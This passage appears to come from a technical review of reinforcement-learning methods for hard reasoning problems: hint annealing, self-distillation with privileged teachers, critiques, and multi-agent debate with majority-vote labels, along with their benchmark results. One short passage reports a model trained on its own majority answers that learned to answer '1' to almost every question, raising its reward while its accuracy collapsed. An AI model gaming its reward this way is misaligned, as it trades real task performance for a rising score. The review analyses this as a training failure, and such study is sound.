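$$\beta_t = \min\left(1,\; \kappa\left(\frac{n_t}{n_t + m_t}\right)^{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the weight is 0.44 when 60% of problems fail completely and 30% are mixed. It drops to 0.08 when 20% fail and 50% are mixed.

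But the weight can rise again. If the model later solves 80% of problems on every attempt, solves 10% only on some attempts, and never solves the other 10%, the weight returns to 0.25. HATCH therefore doesn't guarantee that training ends with a period without hints, although a similar period without prefixes helped Beliaev's model.

HATCH also trains the policy to write better hints from reference solutions, rewarding it for hints that raise the success rate. Learning to write hints can interfere with learning to solve problems, so the trainer removes any part of the hint-writing update that opposes the problem-solving update.

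Across nine mathematics benchmarks, HATCH beat the best competing method by 1.02 points on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 2.84 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4.32 on Qwen3-8B. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the model solves so few problems. It averaged only 5.39% with GRPO, and its AIME scores move in steps of 1.11 points, or one correct answer in 90. The results for the larger models are better evidence, but the gains combine the effects of annealing and of training the model to write hints.

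### Steering without showing the model a solution

Many hard problems have a known answer but no written solution. Three methods from 2026 guide the model without showing it a solution, although one of these methods still gives a solution to a second model.

Cui and colleagues look for strategies the model already knows. They group its rollouts by their internal representations, describe each group as a strategy, and test whether instructing the model to use that strategy changes its behavior. For Qwen2.5 models, five of seven candidate strategies passed this test. The model usually relies on one strategy for a given problem. When all rollouts for a problem failed, further rollouts with the best alternative strategy solved more problems than the same number with the usual strategy or with no instruction.

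Because it isn't known in advance which strategy will work, the trainer first samples two rollouts with each of the five strategies and two with the bare prompt. It then allocates an average of ten more rollouts per problem to the prompts most likely to yield both successes and failures. The method recovered 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO. After training on DAPO-MATH-17K, the 7B model averaged 36.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% with GRPO. The 3B model averaged 28.1%, compared with 27.2% with GRPO. The method needs only the model's own rollouts and a verifier, but it can't help when none of the model's strategies works.

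*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that steers the model as it writes. When the model reaches the end of a sentence and is unsure how to continue, the network picks a word that could change the direction of the argument, such as "However" or "Since", and raises its probability to 0.5. The network steers eight of the ten rollouts in each group. It learns from the same advantages as the policy, so it picks words more often if they tend to lead to success.

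The policy trains as if it had sampled the steering words on its own, with no correction for the boost. This mismatch affects only a few words in each response, so it may do less harm than failing to correct for an entire hint. But a word whose probability was boosted from 0.01 to 0.5 still gets full credit.

The method doesn't need solutions to the training problems, but Yang and colleagues first train the steering network on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, an advantage the competing methods don't have. Across two models and two training algorithms, Guided-RLVR's average pass@16 or pass@128 was 1.1 to 2.8 points above that of the strongest alternative. The tests covered ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks, so they don't show how often a steering word helps the model solve a problem it otherwise never solves.

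A second model can provide more specific guidance. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses *joint decoding*, in which a teacher model reads an expert solution and the student sees only the problem. At each step, the program finds the words that both models rank highly and samples one of them in proportion to the student's probabilities. The student's context never contains the solution, so there is no hint to remove later.

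If the student gives the shared words a total probability of $Z_t$, sampling only from those words divides each one's probability by $Z_t$, so the update multiplies by $Z_t$ to correct for this. The program includes enough of the teacher's choices to keep $Z_t$ above a minimum, and if it can't, it samples from the student alone. The correction factor therefore stays between that minimum and 1 at every step.

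The trainer uses joint decoding only when all eight ordinary rollouts fail, and a correct result replaces one of the failures. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher, joint decoding produced a correct rollout in up to 80% of failed groups. Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way outperformed those trained with GRPO and those trained directly on expert solutions.

The limit on the correction also limits how much the teacher can help. If the minimum is 0.1, no word can become more than ten times as likely as it is under the student. A crucial first word that the student produces 0.5% of the time can rise to 5% at most, and the teacher's guidance can't introduce a word that the student doesn't rank highly.

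## Learning from worked solutions and feedback

A trainer with a written solution can skip the search for a success and train the model to write that solution. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, and it needs neither rollouts nor a verifier. For a problem $x$ with solution tokens $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

If the policy gives the first word of an unusual substitution a probability of 0.005, that word adds 5.3 to the summed loss, while a word with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. The update is therefore strongest for words the policy was unlikely to write, even if the policy's success rate is zero.

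But the unlikely words in a human solution are not always important. People write solutions for other people, so they leave out the routine algebra, failed attempts and checks that a reasoning model writes down. A phrase like "it is easy to see that" may be as improbable as the key substitution, and the loss then gives both the same weight. The model can then learn to skip steps that it needs to work through. Qu and colleagues note that it would be prohibitively expensive to have people write out reasoning in the style models use.

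Fine-tuning also shows the model only correct beginnings. In use, the model continues its own text, so one mistake can lead to a situation that training never covered. Robert and Qader (2026) call this *exposure bias* in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of work up to August 2026. They also cite evidence that a model forgets more of its earlier skills the further training moves it from its original distribution. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting policy, but fine-tuning can move the model any distance from it.

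These effects can make later reinforcement learning harder. If fine-tuning makes the model begin nearly every attempt the same way, the eight rollouts in a group are more likely to all succeed or all fail, which again leaves GRPO without a training signal. Qu and colleagues found that training the model to imitate solutions often limited how much reinforcement learning could improve it afterwards, and that using solutions as off-policy data during reinforcement learning made training unstable. Solutions were more useful in POPE, which uses them as starting points for the model's own attempts.

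Imitation can still give a weak model a useful start, as it did for the 3B model in the BREAD tests on NuminaMath-CoT.

### Adding an expert solution to the group

LUFFY, a method from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), includes correct solutions from a stronger model in the GRPO group. Suppose a group of eight contains seven failed rollouts from the policy and one outside solution with a reward of 1. The outside solution's advantage is about 2.6, the same as for any lone success in a group of eight, so the group produces an update that it would not have produced without the outside solution. If the policy later solves the problem in four of its seven rollouts, the outside solution's advantage drops to 0.77, the same as for each of the policy's own successes.

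With a stronger model's solutions, as with solutions written with a hint, it is hard to decide how much weight to give text that the policy would almost never write. Weighting each word by the ratio of the policy's probability to the stronger model's gives almost no weight to the words the policy is least likely to write. Without any correction, the part of the update that comes from these solutions is supervised fine-tuning with a large weight.

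As a compromise, LUFFY treats the stronger model's probability as 1, so the ratio is the policy's own probability $\pi_t$, and then replaces that ratio with $\pi_t/(\pi_t + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. This changes the weight on the gradient of $\log \pi_t$ from $\pi_t$ to $\gamma\pi_t/(\pi_t+\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights are as follows.

| Policy's probability for the token | Weight with the plain ratio | Weight after reshaping |
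|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

With the plain ratio, a token the policy already favours counts 180 times as much as the rare one, while after reshaping it counts only twice as much. But the reshaped update is biased, because it no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's own success rate.

### Scoring the student's own attempt

*Self-distillation* keeps the expert solution out of the text the model learns to write. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a version called On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which uses one model in two roles. The *student* receives only the problem and writes an attempt. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to reason through the problem afresh. The solution is *privileged information*, which is available during training but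 not when the model is used.

The teacher writes nothing. The program feeds it the student's attempt and records, at every position, the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. It then compares them with the student's probabilities at the same position. For position $n$ in an attempt $\hat y$, with reference solution $s$, the difference is the KL divergence

$$D_n = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

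where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ given $x$, $s$ and $\hat y_{<n}$, and $p_S(v)$ is the student's probability given only $x$ and $\hat y_{<n}$. The loss is the average of $D_n$ over the attempt. Training changes the student alone, and the push on each token's raw score is proportional to $p_T(v) - p_S(v)$.

Suppose the student is partway through the counting problem and there are only three possible next words.

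| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to $D_n$ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expand | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| substitute | 0.01 | 0.55 | 2.20 | +0.54 |
| guess | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The divergence is 1.85, and the update makes "substitute" more likely and "expand" less likely, even though the student almost certainly wrote "expand" here. GRPO could reinforce "substitute" only after sampling it in a successful rollout.

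The formula doesn't use a reward or compare attempts, so a single failed attempt is enough for an update. The signal is zero only if seeing the solution doesn't change the teacher's predictions. But a nonzero signal may not be helpful. If the student takes a wrong turn early in a long attempt, most later positions are part of a failing approach, and there the teacher can at best favour words that lead the student to backtrack.

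OPSD also limits how much any one token can contribute to $D_n$. This keeps a few tokens from dominating the total, but it can make rare words harder to learn. With a limit of 1 in the example, the term for "substitute" would become a constant, so it would no longer raise that word's probability.

Robert and Qader report that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO on mathematics with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO samples eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint and 41.1% at the end of training. The saving in tokens does not carry over to computing time. In one comparison at an equal budget on Qwen3-8B, a step took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 seconds with GRPO. The 1,024-token limit may also be more of a problem on hard problems, where the decisive mistake can come thousands of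 tokens into an attempt.

### Feedback in place of a solution

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt. For a programming task, the trainer runs the student's program and collects the result, such as an index-out-of-range error. The teacher then scores the same program with that error message in its prompt, and should give a lower probability to the faulty loop bound that caused the error. SDPO doesn't need a written solution, but the environment must return more than pass or fail.

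The SDPO teacher also changes during training. Its weights follow a slow-moving average of the student's, or stay partly tied to the original model, so it can benefit from the student's progress without copying each change immediately. Robert and Qader report that SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, and GRPO scored 41.2%.

If the divergence runs from student to teacher, the update has the same form as a GRPO update with a separate advantage for each token:

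$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, c, \hat y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is the feedback or solution. In the example, the sampled word "expand" would have an advantage of $\log(0.40/0.90)$, or −0.81. Everything therefore depends on how $c$ changes the model's predictions.

### A critique that follows the student's steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared two choices of $c$, the context given to the teacher, with each other and with GRPO. They trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than five of 16 attempts. One teacher received a reference solution, and the other received a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger model given both the student's attempt and the reference. The critique repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only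 the wrong ones.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Teacher sees the solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Teacher sees the critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Using the critique gave an average accuracy 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than using the reference solution. The token scores may explain the advantage over the reference solution. A reference solution uses different notation and wording from the student's attempt, so the teacher gave lower probabilities to almost everything the student wrote, even when the attempt was fully correct. With the critique, the scores were positive up to the mistake and sharply negative just after it. The critic had to copy out the correct steps, because when it wrote only that a step was correct, the scores for that step turned negative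 again.

The test set had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so 5.27 points amount to 19 more correct answers out of 360, and the difference in pass@12 is one problem. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each measure. The critic was almost 20 times the size of the student, so the method was not purely self-improvement.

### How much of the solution to show

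Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced the full solution with progressively vaguer descriptions: the name of a strategy, a way of framing the problem that doesn't commit to a method, and the problem's category. Another teacher was given only the final answer. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

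| Teacher sees | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.93% | 60.28% | 62.13% |
| Full solution | 43.89% | 63.43% | 66.67% |
| Strategy | 40.83% | 64.07% | 68.24% |
| Framing | 42.78% | 64.81% | 66.85% |
| Category | 43.61% | 64.63% | 67.22% |
| Answer only | 42.13% | 63.61% | 66.76% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it could not reconstruct a method from a vague hint. The larger models did slightly better with the abstract descriptions. Tian and colleagues repeated the framing and category runs with three random seeds. On the two larger models, the average gains over the full solution ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the model and how they chose the checkpoint. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions the most at every model size, so a large divergence does not reliably indicate how much the student will learn.

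Category descriptions averaged 18 tokens and full solutions 657, yet training with either produced most of the same improvement. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding that a worked solution to a different problem, even one with deliberate errors, can preserve much of OPSD's gain. If so, much of what the student learns is a general change in how it reasons, rather than the missing step for the problem it is given. That change would still raise benchmark scores, but it gives less reason to expect progress on a problem that needs one particular idea.

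Robert and Qader propose a rule that the information helps if the student could work it out alone when solving the problem, and does harm if the student has to presuppose it. They rank the bare answer as riskiest and partial feedback as safest, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this order. Tian and colleagues' results fit the rule where abstract descriptions beat the full solution, but fit it less well for the bare answer, which did about as well as the full solution on the two larger models.

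The rule draws on evidence that a teacher model given the answer discourages the student from searching. The teacher assigns lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to drop them. Robert and Qader cite tests in which this lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, although the same information helped models that answer more directly. In another cited test, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. On hard problems, that loss outweighs the gain, because the rare successes depend on trying different approaches.

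### Scores that miss the error

A teacher that has the solution in its prompt may still not react to the student's mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and two others had to agree. The researchers then compared how much the solution changed the teacher's predictions just after the first error with how much it changed them after correct sentences in the same attempt.

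For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations, which is close to no reaction. Averaging the scores over the whole attempt didn't help either, because the average did not reliably distinguish correct from wrong attempts at the same problem. Using an 8B model as the teacher made little difference.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is itself a reasoning task, because it requires comparing the attempt with a solution that may take a different route. A teacher that only predicts the next token cannot write out that comparison. When the teacher instead saw a critique that GPT-5.2 had written from the same solution, the reaction at the error rose to between 0.75 and 0.99 standard deviations. On the logic puzzles, the teacher's most likely next word was a self-correction such as "Wait" or "But" 24% of the time after an error, compared with 8%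 after correct sentences. When the teacher saw only the solution, both figures were 5%.

A small model critiques its own work poorly. GPT-5.2's critiques quoted text within five sentences of a marked error in 57–67% of wrong attempts, compared with 18–21% for Qwen3-1.7B's. In one critique of a logic puzzle attempt, Qwen3-1.7B accepted every wrong conclusion and then copied the reference answer.

A teacher can also help without locating the error. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone scored 50.9%. Adding a critique-based term raised this by 5.5 points, while adding a teacher that saw the solution raised it by 5.8. Using both reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when the model wrote its own critiques. In the solution-based method, the verifier still determined whether an attempt became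 more or less likely, and the teacher affected only how the update was distributed among the tokens. This may explain why an imprecise signal did no harm, but it also means the method provides no training signal when every attempt in the group fails.

### When dense signals made training worse

Nguyen and colleagues had much worse results with gpt-oss-20b. For each attempt, a judge model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one, and each token's score was the difference in its log-probability given the two explanations. They tried five ways of adding these scores to GRPO, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone. These gaps are far too large to be ordinary noise, even on such a small test.

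The scores contained almost no information about success. A randomly chosen correct attempt outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 50.5% of the time. The judge model, given the same material, picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the token probabilities did not reflect information that was available in the material.

The same test gave a different result on biology questions, where Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and gave the teacher the correct answer. The scores ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one 81–92% of the time, and accuracy on 50 new questions rose by 27 to 28 points. Some of that separation is expected, because a teacher given the answer will score attempts that state it higher. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores separate right from wrong before training on them. But the check needs correct attempts, so it can't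 be run on problems the model never solves. A trainer would have to run it on easier problems and assume that the result carries over.

The problem is worse on long tasks. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to fix programs that don't compile. An attempt involves about 20 rounds of reading files, editing and compiling, and can exceed 10,000 tokens. Both OPSD and a related method that trains on the teacher's own attempts did worse than stable GRPO. OPSD made the model's outputs less varied and its tool use worse, while the other method made the model stop too early. The researchers argue that a few decisions determine whether a repair succeeds, and that matching the teacher on thousands of routine tokens outweighs learning those decisions.

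More detailed credit did help when it applied to whole steps. In the same study, a strong model rated each tool call, and the trainer used the ratings to redistribute the GRPO update within an attempt. Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0. As with critiques, an explicit judgement about a particular step worked better than a general preference spread over every token.

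Robert and Qader conclude that OPSD is a promising research technique but that developers should not yet use it naively in production. Nearly all the papers they reviewed are preprints less than six months old, and most test a single family of models with no more than a few billion parameters. They warn that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, so a gain shown only on Qwen may have little to do with the method.

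### Tests on problems with no successes

Few of these experiments tested self-distillation where it should matter most, when every attempt at a problem fails. Nguyen and colleagues switched off the token scores whenever all attempts in a group received the same reward. In their run on 320 puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues used critiques only in groups with at least one success. Kara and Ersoy chose problems within the student's reach because, when an attempt went wrong from the start, the critic wrote a complete solution and the token scores resembled those from a reference solution. The advantage of a step-by-step critique may therefore shrink as problems get harder.

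Maniparambil and colleagues ran the most direct test, though it was small. They chose four logic puzzles with 16 characters each, which Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed in all 64 attempts. When every rollout in a group failed, the model critiqued its own attempts with the solution in view. They then used the change in its token probabilities around the quoted error as the advantage, and balanced it with a positive advantage on the text before the error. After 30 steps of 32 rollouts, GRPO had solved one puzzle by chance and never solved the other three. Training with critiques solved two of those three. They ran each method only once, so luck could explain some of the difference.

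Critiques also helped without any training. Olmo-3-32B-Think had failed all eight attempts at each of 19 difficult mathematics problems. The researchers cut each wrong attempt at the first sentence flagged in the model's own critique, inserted the critique and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% when they cut at a fixed point and inserted only an instruction to correct its reasoning. The model had seen the solution when it wrote the critique, so the higher figure could include some leaked answers.

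SDPO can work on a single hard question without being given a solution. The model attempts the question, receives feedback, updates on that feedback and tries again. Robert and Qader report that SDPO was as likely to find a correct answer as ordinary repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. At a success rate of 0.001, a threefold reduction would still mean hundreds of attempts before the first success.

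## Debate among copies of a model as a source of training pairs

Copies of one model can produce preference pairs by discussing a problem, without an answer key, whereas worked solutions and critiques usually come from outside the model. In *cooperative debate*, each copy first answers the question alone, then reads the others' reasoning and writes a new answer, possibly over several rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. All the copies try to find the right answer, unlike in adversarial debate, where opponents argue before a judge.

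Suppose three copies answer a counting problem with 412, 290 and 410. After receiving the first copy's solution, the third adds a case it had missed and changes its answer to 412, while the second keeps 290. The majority answer is now 412, so the two final responses that end in 412 are labeled chosen, and the one that ends in 290 is the rejected response in both pairs. If $m$ of $M$ copies give the majority answer, the debate produces $m(M-m)$ pairs, so a unanimous group produces none.

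### Training on the majority's reasoning

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call this method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. In their experiments, three copies of a model each gave an initial answer and revised it once, with at most 256 tokens per response. They trained four models with two to eight billion parameters on 1,500 problems from each dataset and tested them on 500 others. During training, the prompt includes the other copies' earlier reasoning, so the model also learns to use it.

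They compared DPO on these pairs with three other ways of using the majority answer. The first fine-tunes the model only on majority responses. The second runs GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise. The third uses KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad without pairing them. The table shows accuracy for Llama-8B.

| Training | MATH, one copy | MATH, debate | MathQA, one copy | MathQA, debate |
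|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.93% | 32.80% | 29.67% | 44.60% |
| Fine-tuning on majority responses | 23.16% | 34.13% | 30.84% | 44.13% |
| GRPO | 29.66% | 45.93% | 33.07% | 57.27% |
| KTO | 39.42% | 53.93% | 38.42% | 62.00% |
| DPO | 46.00% | 59.67% | 51.18% | 69.27% |

The two headline gains, 26.87% for debate on MATH and 21.51% for a single copy on MathQA, are in percentage points. The relative increases are 82% and 72%.

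Samanta and colleagues argue that preference training works better because it compares whole chains of reasoning. But GRPO sampled new responses during training while DPO used stored responses from the debates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. GRPO also did better than DPO on MATH and MathQA with a fourth model, Phi-4B.

Some of the improvement came from giving readable answers within the token limit. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of unreadable responses fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. On GPQA, a science test that normally has four answer choices, the same model's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the token limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning.

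### Keeping the copies different

Training a model repeatedly on its own majority answers tends to stop helping after a few rounds because its responses become too similar. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) try to delay this by training each copy of the model on different data. Three copies become generators, which write the first answers, and three become critics, which revise them.

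Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the final majority. Each critic trains on its own debate transcripts that end with the majority answer, including some that began with a different one. This is ordinary fine-tuning, so the method discards minority responses instead of using them as rejected examples.

Over five rounds of training, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. The accuracy of a single model trained on the debate results peaked after one round and then declined. The MATH problems came from the three easiest of five difficulty levels. Running the method requires six separately trained models.

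### When most copies are wrong

On a hard problem, the majority is usually wrong. Suppose each of five copies solves the problem with probability $p = 0.1$, and all the wrong copies give the same answer because they overlook the same case. Assume for now that no copy changes its answer during the debate.

| Correct copies | Probability | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | None |
| 1 or 2 | 40.1% | Wrong answer chosen, correct answer rejected |
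| 3 or 4 | 0.9% | Correct answer chosen, wrong answer rejected |
| 5 | 0.001% | None |

With five copies and a success rate of 0.1, about 41% of groups produce pairs, and in 98% of those the majority label prefers a wrong response to a correct one. If four copies are wrong and one is correct, a verifier would give the correct response an advantage of +2 in GRPO, while the majority label trains the model against it. If this training lowers the success rate to 0.05, the chance that a group of five contains any correct answer falls from 41% to 23%.

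Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, with two possible answers and a success rate below one half, the chance of a wrong majority approaches 1 as more copies vote. If each copy is right 40% of the time, the majority is correct 32% of the time with five copies and about 7% with 51.

A vote can pick the correct answer even when most copies are wrong, if their wrong answers differ enough. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the correct answer if it is more likely than any other answer, even if its probability is far below one half. Five copies are rarely enough, though. At $p = 0.1$, with every wrong answer different, the vote picks the correct answer only about 15% of the time, because usually no two copies agree and the program has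 to choose one of the five answers at random.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when it has strong support and a clear lead. This rule would remove many labels based on scattered answers, but it would probably still accept a wrong answer with four votes out of five.

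*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on its own majority answers, came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on benchmark questions without using the answers. On AIME 2025, all three methods that reward agreement collapsed on the two weakest models, which started at 0.3% and 0.8% accuracy. The same methods improved the other three models, which started at 2.4% or higher. A model that averages 2.4% can still solve a few problems fairly often, and those problems may have provided enough correct labels.

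Training can still improve a model when many of the labels are wrong. Llama-8B's majority answer after debate was correct on 32.8% of the MATH test problems, so roughly two-thirds of its training labels were probably wrong. When Samanta and colleagues trained it with GRPO, its debate accuracy on MATH still reached 44.8% with majority answers as labels, compared with 48.6% with true answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. If the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out over a large batch, and what remains points in the same direction as an update from true answers. In five models, the two kinds of update agreed as closely as two independent updates from true answers did, though training on true answers still gave better final results. Cancellation can improve a model's general skill,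 but it doesn't correct the label on any one hard problem. Errors also don't cancel when they all push the model in the same direction, as they did when the model learned to answer "1".

### How a correct minority can win

Discussion can correct a wrong majority only if correct reasoning is more persuasive than wrong reasoning. Suppose each copy reads one other response, chosen at random from a large group. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong copy switches after reading a correct solution, and $b$ the chance that a correct copy switches after reading a wrong one. The expected success rate after one round is

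$$p' = p + p(1-p)(a-b).$$

When $p = 0.1$, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the success rate rises from 10% to 13.6%. It stays at 10% if $a$ and $b$ are equal and falls if wrong solutions are more persuasive than correct ones.

Choi and colleagues model a debate in which reading other copies' answers doesn't change a copy's expected accuracy. Each copy has a weight for each answer and adds one to an answer's weight every time it reads that answer. If the correct answer has a weight of 1 and the wrong answers have a combined weight of 9, the copy answers correctly 10% of the time. Five responses from similar copies contain 0.5 correct answers on average, so after the copy reads them, the correct answer's expected share of the weight is 1.5/15, which is still 10%. In their experiments, the average accuracy of individual copies also stayed nearly the same from round to round.

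They then changed the rules so that a copy that reached the correct answer kept it, which makes $b$ zero. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. The program needs the true answer to apply this rule, so the result shows only how much debate could improve the score if correct copies never changed their answers.

Hu and colleagues give conditions under which debate beats voting, in a theory that *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares with the neutral one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that giving confident copies more influence favours correct answers if copies tend to be more confident when they are correct. This weighting could do harm on a hard problem where the model is confident in a common mistake.

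If only one copy out of five is correct, it may not produce a correct majority even with persuasive reasoning, because at least two of the other four must switch to its answer. If the correct copy keeps its answer and each of the others switches independently with probability 0.2, a correct majority forms in 18% of groups, compared with 69% at a probability of 0.5.

At least one copy also has to find the correct answer first. If copies only choose among the answers already given, the final vote's accuracy cannot exceed pass@5, which is 41% at $p = 0.1$, 4.9% at $p = 0.01$ and 0.5% at $p = 0.001$. The experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026) fit this limit, since debate improved results most where the first responses included correct answers that voting had missed.

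### Training one model to solve and to critique

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge competing solutions better. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), uses a verifier with known answers, so a wrong majority answer can't become the training label.

The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. As in DAPO, the trainer discards the group if all eight rewards are equal. Otherwise, it takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and puts them in a new prompt in random order. The model reads both and writes four or eight new responses, which the verifier also scores. The update uses both the first solutions and the new responses.

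A second way to choose pairs is to pick two solutions at random. If only one of the eight is correct, a random pair includes it 25% of the time. Choosing by frequency can leave it out if two wrong answers are more common. When the pair includes the correct solution, that solution acts much like a hint written by the model itself.

Because SDRL discards uniform groups, it cannot start from a problem that the model fails in all eight attempts.

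On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3% accuracy per attempt when trained using SDRL with frequency-based pairs, compared with 52.7% when trained using DAPO. After a debate among five copies of the model, accuracy was 61.6% with SDRL and 53.6% with DAPO. SDRL generated up to twice as many responses per training problem as DAPO, which could explain part of the gain.

Liu and colleagues also explain why extra rounds bring smaller improvements. In their version of the belief model, a copy's own critique raises its expected belief in the correct answer by

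$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

per round. Here $\delta$ measures how much the critique favours the correct answer beyond the copy's current belief, $S$ is the total weight accumulated so far, and $C$ is the weight added each round. Since $S$ keeps growing, the same quality of critique has less effect later. The copies also become more alike as they read the same responses. Five copies whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent votes.

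A stronger model can supply correct reasoning that the copies lack. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025), Mistral-7B debated three larger models, and known answers were used to label the responses. With preference training, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 8.02% to 17.32%. Fine-tuning on the correct responses alone gave 17.64%, so preference training added nothing on that benchmark.

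### Does debate add more than voting?

Five copies of a model write 15 responses if they answer once and then debate for two rounds, but only five if they answer once and vote. Choi and colleagues nevertheless found that voting did better on average across seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 76.9% and the best form of debate scored 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%.

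The Qwen result depends heavily on one simple arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. Without that test, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Voting's advantage with Llama was more consistent. Results also varied by model in *When Debate Helps*, where debate improved little on voting with Qwen2.5-3B but gave a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Training a model for debate can change how debate compares with voting. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the DAPO-trained Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.2% with voting and 53.6% with debate, while the SDRL model scored 56.7% with voting and 61.6% with debate. But each debate used ten responses and each vote only five. With four votes per problem on MATH500 and 32 on the other three benchmarks, the SDRL model reached 65.0% without debate.

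Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, compared debate with voting, using three different models instead of copies of one. They gave voting extra samples to bring the compute it used closer to that of debate. On hard MATH problems, debate scored 65.7% and the best voting method 64.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, debate scored 63.7% and voting 66.2%. Adding a trained program that chose which responses each model should read raised debate's score to 68.2% on MATH and 66.3% on MMLU-Pro. With only 100 test questions per benchmark, debate's resulting 0.1-point lead over voting on MMLU-Pro is not evidence of an advantage.

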